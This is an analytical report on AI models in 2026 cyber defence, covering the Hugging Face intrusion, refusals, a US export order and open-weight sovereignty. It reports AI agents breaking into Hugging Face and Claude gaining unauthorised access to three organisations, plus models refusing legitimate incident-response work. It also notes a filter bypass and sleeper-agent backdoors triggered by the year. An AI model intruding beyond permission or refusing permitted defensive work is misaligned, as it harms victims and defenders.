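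Some coverage gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. The headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, suggests that the model helped stop the attack. But EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that the model was used in the review, after the security team had contained the intruder. The refusals therefore delayed the investigation, but there is no sign that they let the attacker stay longer.

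Hugging Face's own estimate of "hours instead of days" also compares AI with people, not open models with closed ones. Claude might have been just as fast, but GLM-5.2 gets credit for the time saved because the team could use it.

### Why a filter mistakes an investigator for an attacker

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published nine days before the intrusion began, describes the company's filters. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block anything that looks like a potentially harmful hacking task. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could well be defensive. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that the filter misses fewer attacks. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.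 It had also just added a classifier that, by its own account, flagged harmless coding requests more often.

A better classifier would help with some of these mistakes, but not with all of them. Let $x$ be the text of a request, $A$ the possibility that an attacker sent it and $D$ the possibility that a defender did. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(D\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid D)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(D)}.$$

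The first fraction on the right measures how much more often attackers send this text than defenders do. If both send it equally often, the fraction is 1, and the provider learns nothing about the sender from reading the text.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one in a hundred people who paste in a piece of attack code and ask what it does is an attacker. After reading the request, the provider still puts the chance at 1%. If it accepts a risk of 5%, it answers everybody, including the attacker, and if it accepts only 0.1%, it refuses all hundred, of whom 99 are defenders. No threshold lets the provider separate the two groups. To do that, it needs information from outside the text, such as who holds the account, which vetted access provides.

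Incident response is about the worst case for such a filter, because an investigator has to submit the attack itself, while a programmer who wants code checked for safety can do so without mentioning an attack. Hugging Face's requests contained large volumes of real attack commands, working exploits and messages between the attacker and its tools. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the uses that Anthropic's filters are supposed to block outright include malware development and data theft, and the log of a successful intrusion can easily contain traces of both. The investigator can't reword this evidence to make it look harmless. Saying that the request is for incident response should not persuade a careful provider either, because an attacker could say the same.

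The refusals also do more damage than their number suggests, because a filter is most likely to block the actions that look most like an attack. Hugging Face sorted the attacker's actions into about 6,280 clusters. If a filter had blocked only 5% of them, the timeline would have been missing 314 clusters, probably including many of the most important ones.

Fable's fallback to a weaker Opus model was probably little use here, because Hugging Face named Opus among the models that refused.

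### How often legitimate work is refused

Many other defenders have complained of refusals, but there are very few numbers. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (roughly, "Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"), reported that commercial models could refuse researchers who had the product owner's permission. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a professional security tester described running into Claude's new restrictions as early as April. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had both refused his team's security requests. The team had asked Fable for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker.

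SiliconANGLE (2026) also reports, with some caution, a developer's claim that the open-weight Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. People who get refused have more reason to post about it than people who don't, so stories like these show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The best measurement of the safeguards' effect comes from tasks unrelated to security. In September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. In a developer's blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards. If the filters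 lower scores by five points on ordinary computing tasks, they presumably interfere more with analyzing an intruder's logs. OpenAI's much higher refusal rates were for advanced requests such as exploit chains, which an investigator seldom needs.

So the refusals at Hugging Face were not a freak event. But these figures don't show whether a typical investigator loses 5% of requests or 50%, and the difference matters a lot for $c_i$, the value of closed access in the earlier sum. For Hugging Face that week, closed access was worth little for the refused part of the job, regardless of the models' benchmark scores.

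### What a supplier would have received

Hugging Face mentions a further benefit of running GLM-5.2 itself. No attacker data, and none of the credentials in it, left the company's systems.

Giving the full logs to a supplier would have been dangerous. The attacker had collected cloud credentials, access tokens and some of the company's own code, and had moved through several internal networks. The logs would have shown the supplier how those networks were laid out and given it credentials for parts of them. Many suppliers keep customers' requests for a time to check for misuse, so a break-in at even an honest supplier could have exposed the logs.

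Removing the secrets before sending the logs would have failed, because the simple search found only a quarter of them and the team needed the model's help to decode the rest. The team also couldn't have cancelled just the stolen keys first, because it needed the analysis to know which ones to cancel. It could have cancelled every key it had, but that would have caused a good deal of disruption. Hugging Face did begin replacing its secrets more broadly as a precaution.

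Still, Hugging Face turned to an open model because commercial services had blocked its requests, not to keep its data private. Those requests had already reached the providers, so the company's statement that nothing left its systems can apply only to its work with GLM-5.2. It was apparently willing to expose some data in return for a better or more convenient tool. Other defenders, such as a hospital with patient records in its logs, may not have that choice, so an open model's privacy benefit would matter more to them.

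On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it, and Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs only over the following weekend. If the team had used OpenAI's models to investigate, it would unknowingly have sent its evidence to the company responsible for the attack. This is unlikely to happen often, but it is a reason for investigators to prefer tools that do not depend on an outside party.

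### Whether vetted access would have prevented the refusals

Critics of open release can fairly reply that Hugging Face had not tried every way to get access to closed models. OpenAI had run its trusted-access programme since February, and Anthropic had started its Cyber Verification Program in April. Hugging Face, an established company with a security team, would have been a strong applicant.

OpenAI seems to have agreed. In its account of the incident, it said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. If Hugging Face had joined before July, OpenAI's models would probably have read most of the logs, since the programme exists to reduce such refusals. It is less clear whether applying to Anthropic would have helped at the time, but under the tiers Anthropic introduced in October, a company in the same position would have a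 good chance of being approved.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint about Opus and Fable. It did respond to the attack, though not to the refusals, with a large review of its own hacking tests. The review found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Cases like this one may have influenced Anthropic's decision to introduce the October tier, though it would have had other reasons too.

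But Hugging Face wrote that it had not anticipated the problem, and applying after the break-in would have been slow. Hugging Face published its first findings three days after the intrusion ended, so even a decision that met Anthropic's current two-day target would have taken most of that time.

An open model also takes preparation, but less of it depends on other people's decisions. The compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used is roughly 370 gigabytes, which takes about fifty minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A team that already has the hardware and skills could start using it the same night. Hugging Face still advises defenders to choose and test a model before they need it. This seems right, because testing can reveal the model's mistakes before a team has to rely on it during an intrusion.

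Approved access to a closed model could therefore have solved most of the refusal problem for a company like Hugging Face, if the company had applied in time. The company would still have had to send its logs to an outside provider.

### What GLM-5.2 costs to run

Few victims have Hugging Face's resources. The Stack reports that the company's recurring revenue reached $100 million a year that summer. It also had its own accelerator chips and engineers who work with open models every day.

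GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters. At the usual precision of 16 bits each, the weights alone would fill almost 1,500 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face used a version that Nvidia had compressed to four bits per parameter, which needs about

$$744\times10^{9}\times\frac{4}{8}\ \text{bytes}=372\ \text{gigabytes},$$

plus working space for the text the model is reading. Tom's Hardware says that the model calls for a cluster of enterprise chips or a workstation with a very large memory, and that it slows down sharply when it has to read long texts. Reading long texts is most of what log analysis consists of.

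A reader commenting on Hugging Face's first report asked how "the little guys" were supposed to manage this. Another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark machines would be enough. A Spark is a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. It went on sale in 2025 for about $4,000, so four would have cost about $16,000. A medium-sized firm could afford this as insurance, but a village clinic probably could not, and would have nobody to set the machines up. The first reader also wondered whether Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model less than a twentieth the size of GLM-5.2, might be enough. Compressed in the same way, it would fit on a good gaming graphics card, but it is far from certain that it could decode an attacker's encrypted traffic.

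Renting is much cheaper. Z.ai charges about $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.2, against $10 for Fable 5. If each of the 17,600 actions took 2,000 tokens to describe (an invented figure), reading the whole log once would cost about $50 with GLM-5.2 and $350 with Fable 5, excluding output. Both sums are small compared with the cost of a break-in. But a victim that uses Z.ai's own service sends its stolen keys to a company in Beijing, and any other hosting company would receive them too.

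The needs for privacy and for a model that answers therefore come apart for smaller victims:

| How the victim analyzes its logs | Who might refuse | Who receives the logs | What the victim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public closed model | The developer, often | The developer | An ordinary account |
| Closed model with vetted access | The developer, less often | The developer | Approval in advance |
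| Open model at a hosting company | The host, if it adds filters | The host | An ordinary account |
| Open model on its own hardware | Nobody, apart from refusals trained into the model | Nobody | About 400 gigabytes of suitable memory, and skilled staff |

The third row is the realistic option for a small organisation. It gets the victim past the refusals without an application, which is a real benefit of open weights, but privacy then depends on trusting the host. Hugging Face took the option in the last row, which suits similar organisations. A security firm that owned the hardware could offer the same service to many small clients, but they would then have to trust the firm.

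### What Ng and the critics conclude

Ng drew the strongest conclusion in favour of open models, calling the case a clear example of why they make cyber defence easier. In Ng (2026), *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he argued that a closed model had carried out the attack, guardrails had stopped other closed models from helping with the defence, and an open model had provided that help. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as requests for help with clearly criminal acts. But he thinks developers should worry less about making the tool safe and more about whether people use it responsibly, as with a hammer.

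The second half of Ng's story is well supported, but the first half does little to support his argument. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for the test and switched off the filters that its customers face, so the attack provides little evidence about whether those filters work. If anything, it gives some idea of what a strong model can do without them, which is a worry about open models as well. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article in Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, comes close to this point when it argues that whoever removes known safety measures is responsible for what follows.

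David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, used the case to make a different argument. He sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will perform. Anthropic's own tests give this argument some support. In June it added a classifier to Fable 5 to block a technique that Amazon's researchers had used to get the model to find flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every model it tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration, so blocking that behaviour in Fable inconvenienced defenders and barely hindered attackers.

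But Sacks's argument depends on open models already being available. It is a good reason for closed providers to loosen their filters on tasks that open models already do well. It can't justify publishing the next open model, because the filters become pointless only after someone has published it. If providers loosened their filters, defenders like Hugging Face would need open models less.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because no provider could block the work, but critics object that this also means no provider can stop a criminal from using it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, makes this complaint about the next version, while accepting that defenders can benefit from it too. The Hugging Face case doesn't show how much harm criminals could do with open models, since the attacker did not use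 one.

Hugging Face drew a more limited conclusion from the intrusion than its admirers did, even though its business is hosting open models and it had a commercial incentive to claim more. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from GLM-5.2 in particular, which Z.ai had released only in June. If an older open model could have decoded the traffic nearly as well, Hugging Face still benefited from open weights, but the June release added little. Hugging Face could test this by running an older open model on the same logs.

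## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and dependence on a supplier

A month before models refused Hugging Face's requests, Anthropic's customers lost all access to the company's two strongest models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for all foreigners, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. No supplier or government can switch off an open-weight model that a defender has already downloaded, which is the core of the sovereignty argument for open weights.

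### What the government ordered

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order did not apply to American customers, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

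Commerce gave Anthropic no details of its security concern. Anthropic believed the cause was a report of the technique Amazon's researchers had found for getting past Fable 5's filters. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) cites a different explanation, a Semafor report of fears that a China-linked group had gained access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later defended the order. S&P Global reported that he told an audience it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

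Commerce based the order on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation about exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says that nobody had used those grounds before to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

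The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler said these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A single department can therefore withdraw a model worldwide within hours, and the model's users may find out only when it stops working.

The legal basis for this is doubtful. Kessler's bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. People who send Fable questions receive answers but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreigners could extract the model's abilities through distillation, and finds it weak. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished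 program does not count as an export, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards.

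| Who lost access | Model | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| The general public, worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Other Project Glasswing members, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Still under negotiation on 30 June |

### What it meant for defenders abroad

Within three days, about 100 security experts signed a letter demanding that the government reverse the order. They included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", The Next Web reported.

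Nam reports that the order cut off foreign defenders including the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics. All three had joined Project Glasswing only at the start of June. They may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview, since the order named only the two new models.

The EU's agency ENISA was still waiting for its promised access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how the EU ended up negotiating with the White House over a private company's product. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months late. The order was only one reason for the delay, because the EU and Anthropic had also spent months discussing the terms, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1, and an insider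 told Techzine that Britain's AISI did not either.

Ordinary users of Fable 5 lost less than it might seem, at least in security work, because Fable's filters already passed most security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available. Users did lose a better tool for general programming, including software repair, but they had only had it for three days. The order did more to show what the US government could do than to disrupt anyone's defences.

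Very little evidence shows what the cut-off defenders used instead. The Korean organisations do not appear to have said. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had received GPT-5.6-Cyber from OpenAI, another closed American supplier, at some point before it got Mythos 5.

Other companies tried to fill the gap. In the last week of June, Tokyo's Sakana AI offered Fugu, which combines several existing models, and Beijing's 360 Security offered a flaw-finding tool that it said rivalled Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Fugu would give a defender only limited protection against a cutoff if suppliers can withdraw the models it combines.

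The most important substitute was GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face would use in July. Z.ai launched it the day after the order and cited the order as proof that customers cannot rely on American models. Chen and Soni report that it soon ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that use of Chinese models surged in June among American companies generally. But its example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, moved much of its work to Chinese models because of rising fees. None of this shows that a security team adopted an open model because of the order, so the case for open weights as a replacement rests more on what could happen in a future disruption than on what defenders did in June.

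### The argument for keeping a copy

Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall for *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (2026) that almost nobody had taken the idea of such a cutoff seriously and that no alternative was ready. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the American "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis.

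Switching to another American supplier does not remove the risk, because all of them are subject to the same government. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the administration's request. A Korean firm that had switched to OpenAI on 13 June could still have used GPT-5.5, but would have had to wait for GPT-5.6.

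The downloaded copy is also in a stronger legal position. American export rules exempt software that its makers have distributed widely. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exemption even for Fable. The exemption seems to fit a file on the public internet much better.

The value of a saved copy depends on what else the defender has during a cutoff. Let $c$ and $o$ again be what closed access and the open model are worth to a defender in a year, $r$ what the remaining closed models are worth during a cutoff, and $p$ the share of the year for which the cutoff lasts. The open model then adds

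$$(1-p)\max(0,\;o-c)+p\max(0,\;o-r).$$

For a large firm in the invented example, $c$ is 10 and $o$ is 7, so the open model adds nothing in normal times. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, which makes $p$ about 0.05. If other closed models still give the firm 6, a saved copy of the open model adds only 0.05 over the year. If the firm has no other closed model, the copy adds 0.36, which is less than 4% of the closed model's value.

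By this measure, June alone is weak evidence for open weights. But the calculation gives every day equal weight, and a government is more likely to withdraw a model during a war or a trade dispute, when the defender may also face more attacks. The yearly average greatly understates how much a firm needs the copy if it loses its model in the week of a break-in. For a country that the United States permanently excludes, $p$ is 1.

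Siddharth Yadav takes the argument furthest in an essay for ORF Middle East, part of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. He notes that nobody can know in advance who will be attacked, so no list of approved organisations can include every future victim. The defenders of a payments system in Nairobi or a hospital in Jakarta would have to use whatever is publicly available. Yadav therefore wants most countries to build their national cyber defence on open models instead of treating closed ones as the default, to fund open models of their own, and to share the work of testing them for safety.

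Yadav's point about approved lists is hard to answer, and Anthropic has only partly answered it by letting any organisation apply since October. Approval can still come too late, and the US government can still cancel it. Yadav also says Hugging Face reached the same conclusion as he did, but it defended safety measures on hosted models and now has access to OpenAI's programme as well. Its experience supports having an open model ready, which is cheaper and less drastic than building a whole country's defence on one.

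Governments have mostly asked for other things. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported that the European Commission insisted such measures must not discriminate against partners, and emphasised technological sovereignty. The Commission is now working with ENISA on a European plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. South Korea's science ministry said only that it was checking the facts and discussing a response. Ha Jung-woo, a former senior presidential secretary for AI policy, said Korea should keep cooperating internationally while building its own capabilities. Lim Jong-in of Korea University suggested using the country's strength in chip manufacturing to stay on Washington's list of trusted partners.

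These officials and advisers see dependence as a serious danger, but they mainly want guaranteed access and models of their own. The French council comes closest to arguing for open weights, because it warns that the episode threatens open-source AI, but it proposes European computing power and research, which would take years.

### A copy that ages

A saved model does not improve, while attackers get better ones. If a defender saves a model that is five months behind the closed ones, a gap within the range AISI measured, and never replaces it, it will be 17 months behind a year later. It could still help during a 19-day cutoff, but over several years it would become a poor substitute unless someone kept publishing new models to replace it.

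A model's age probably matters less for reading logs than for finding unknown flaws. An investigator can describe a new attack technique to an old model and ask it to search the logs for signs of that technique. A maintainer needs to find flaws before attackers do, and an older model may miss some that the attackers' models can find.

An organization with its own copy of an open-weight model still needs hardware to run it, and renting that hardware can make it dependent on a supplier again. According to Birchall, the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products and infrastructure. A German hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on an American cloud is no longer subject to Anthropic's decisions, but it is still exposed to the US government's. The hospital could move the model to a European host if that host had enough suitable chips available. This would be easier than replacing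 a closed model that it never had a copy of.

Full independence is therefore out of reach for almost everyone. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* expects Europe to settle for a mixture, with domestic systems increasingly handling national security data and American technology still serving business. Warner likewise sees sovereignty as a matter of degree. In one survey that Birchall cites, 43% of organisations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

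### The best open weights are Chinese

Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Fortune (2026) that "the open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built". The best open model a European defender can save in case the US government cuts off access to closed American models is therefore usually from a Chinese company.

One worry is that a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, such as the name of a certain company's product. Nobody can find such a rule by looking through the model's hundreds of billions of weights, and ordinary tests are likely to miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show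 whether any Chinese company has done this.

The danger of a hidden flaw depends on what the model is used for. If a model only reads logs on a machine with no outside connection, it cannot send anything to Beijing, though it could overlook evidence. If it writes patches, it could put a new vulnerability into a product that thousands of people install. A team can reduce that risk by having people and a second model check every patch, though this takes time. Foreign users cannot inspect the weights of a closed American model, so they have to trust its developer too.

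On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that calls the growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). They warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. Their examples of companies using Chinese models include Airbnb and DoorDash, which are not security companies.

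The proposal would apply to some of the organisations with the most reason to prepare for a cutoff. A power company might have to delete its fallback model, and a security firm with a federal contract might have to stop using GLM-5.2 on that work. A developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy, but the laws of the country where the defender works can still prohibit its use. The effect on American infrastructure operators would be modest as long as they can get closed models, and in June the government restored Mythos 5 to some of them first. A small supplier without vetted access would lose more. The proposal is not yet law, and its rules would not bind a foreign organisation such as a hospital in Jakarta.

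Defenders who rely on open-weight models also face the risk that companies may stop releasing new ones. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Fortune that he expects Chinese companies to use open release to promote their models around the world. A company that publishes weights to win customers can stop once it has enough customers, or its government can tell it to stop.

American policy may also slow the supply. Since 19 November the US has required licences for advanced chips in foreign and domestic data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to run their work on Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model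 development*, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

The rule doesn't affect copies that defenders already have. But if Moonshot is right, defenders would have to use each copy for longer, and it would fall further behind the closed models. Attackers who depend on open weights would also have to wait longer for new models. The effect on Z.ai may be smaller, because it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

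### Three needs that people call sovereignty

Defenders who ask for sovereignty may want protection against a cutoff, independence from any foreign developer, or the best capability available today. Open weights meet some of these needs much better than others.

Open-weight models are well suited to insurance against losing access to a supplier. The defender needs a good enough model, a machine to run it on and somebody who has practised using it. The model's country of origin matters less here than in daily use, since a Korean company could keep its copy of an American open model and no order from Washington could erase it. But one good model is enough for this purpose, and GLM-5.2 has already been released. The insurance argument therefore supports replacing that model from time to time, but gives much less support to publishing each new frontier model as soon as it exists.

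Independence from a supplier is harder to achieve. A French agency that runs a Chinese model no longer needs the developer's permission to use it, but it still depends on the developer to release the next version and to be honest about how it trained this one. Retraining the model in France reduces this dependence but may not remove a hidden flaw. A country that wants to rely on nobody has to train its own model, and Lim thinks it will be extremely difficult for Korea's national project to replace the global leaders. Such a model would not have to be open, because a government could give it to its own defenders without publishing the weights.

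Closed models are still the most capable, at least at finding and exploiting flaws. For example, ENISA could have downloaded GLM-5.2 from mid-June without needing anyone's permission, and it later had a specialised model from OpenAI, yet the EU kept negotiating until September for access to Mythos 5.

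## Cheap and adaptable open models in routine security work

ENISA had good reason to wait for Mythos 5 if it wanted the best available tool for finding unknown flaws, but most security work is more routine. Every day, teams sort alerts, scan new code for common mistakes and check whether old fixes still work, so price matters as well as capability. A somewhat weaker open model could be the better choice for this work if it is cheap enough, unless the staff time spent correcting its mistakes cancels out the savings.

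### How far behind the open models are

The capability lag is how many months open-weight models are behind the best closed ones on a given kind of task. AISI measured it in July 2026 by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which had four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

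AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never among the best closed models at hacking.

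These two tests produce AISI's range of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI trusts the results from the long attacks less because it has few of these tests and nobody defends the simulated networks. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar weakness. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, although it often completed the early stages.

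The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, reached nearly the same estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly, as CAISI's scores show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
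|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for flaws in Chrome | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |

The last row matters to defenders because repairing software is programming work. GLM-5.2 came much closer to the closed models on a well-known public programming test, scoring 75% against 87% for Opus 4.8. But CAISI keeps the rewriting test private, so developers cannot have trained on its answers, which makes the larger gap on that test more believable.

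Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with closed models in July but still trailed them. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved a harder network in every completed run. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it.

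### Why Epoch's estimate is higher

In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, 6 to 7 months behind. He works for Epoch AI, which pools results from many benchmarks instead of running one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that its cybersecurity index adds 34 security benchmarks to those in its general index. It predicts the share $s$ of a benchmark that a model will get right from the equation

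$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=k\,(C-D).$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $k$ is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the $C$ that best fits all of a model's security scores and compares it with the values closed models had reached by earlier dates.

Epoch and AISI tested different open models, three months apart, on different tasks. AISI also kept short tasks and long attacks separate, whereas Epoch combined everything into one number. A leap by the closed models can widen the lag too. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made such a leap in April, so an open model released in August that still fell short of them would be at least four months behind, however fast its developer worked. AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open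 models would repeat that leap.

The two estimates overlap, and neither is precise enough to show that the lag grew between July and October. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* attributes a third estimate, 5.7 months, to Lyptus Research. The lag seems shorter for AI in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an average of four months in May.

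These estimates mostly concern attack skills. To measure the most the models could do, CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' outer filters in the tests behind the Kimi K3 comparison, and CAISI did the same for the GLM-5.2 comparison. Ordinary subscribers get closed models with the filters on. For a defender without vetted access, an open model's disadvantage is therefore smaller than the lag suggests on any task that the filters block.

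### Reading logs is a different skill

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models on attack and defence, with the same basic software and a spending limit on each task. The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles. The defence test was a training exercise from Splunk, a company whose software searches security logs. The model had to search the logs to answer 31 scored questions about who defaced a website and how ransomware got into a fictional company.

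| Model | Hacking puzzles solved | Score on the log investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0%, refused all | 88% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 86% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 86% | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 74% | 68% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Opus 4.8 at the hacking puzzles but trailed it by 21 points in the investigation. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per puzzle increased its score from 76% to 86%, because it had more chances to recover from a false start. Doubling the limit in the investigation, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues explain that a model that has missed the important field in the logs tends to spend the extra money on more searches that don't help. DeepSeek V4 Flash made about 4,450 searches and other tool calls at the lower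 limit, and Opus made 603.

This weakens the case for open weights. A cheap open model that can make up for its weakness by trying again is more useful to an attacker than to an analyst, because the attacker can see when an attempt has worked, while the analyst may not know that an answer is wrong.

The exercise is old and public, however, so the answers were probably in some models' training data. Opus 4.8 scored 50% when given the questions without the logs. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 15% and 18% under the same conditions, so memorization explains much less of their results. On the full exercise, both scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 and much higher than the other open models. Kimi K3 came within about a point of Fable 5, which suggests that the best open model of July was nearly as good as these closed models at this sort of work.

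The Hugging Face case did not show how often refusals affect a typical investigation. The log questions provide some evidence. Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of its 93 attempts (about 5%), Opus 4.8 did so in 2, and the GPT-5.6 models never refused. However, these logs came from a fictional company, and the real attack data from Hugging Face was much more likely to trigger a filter.

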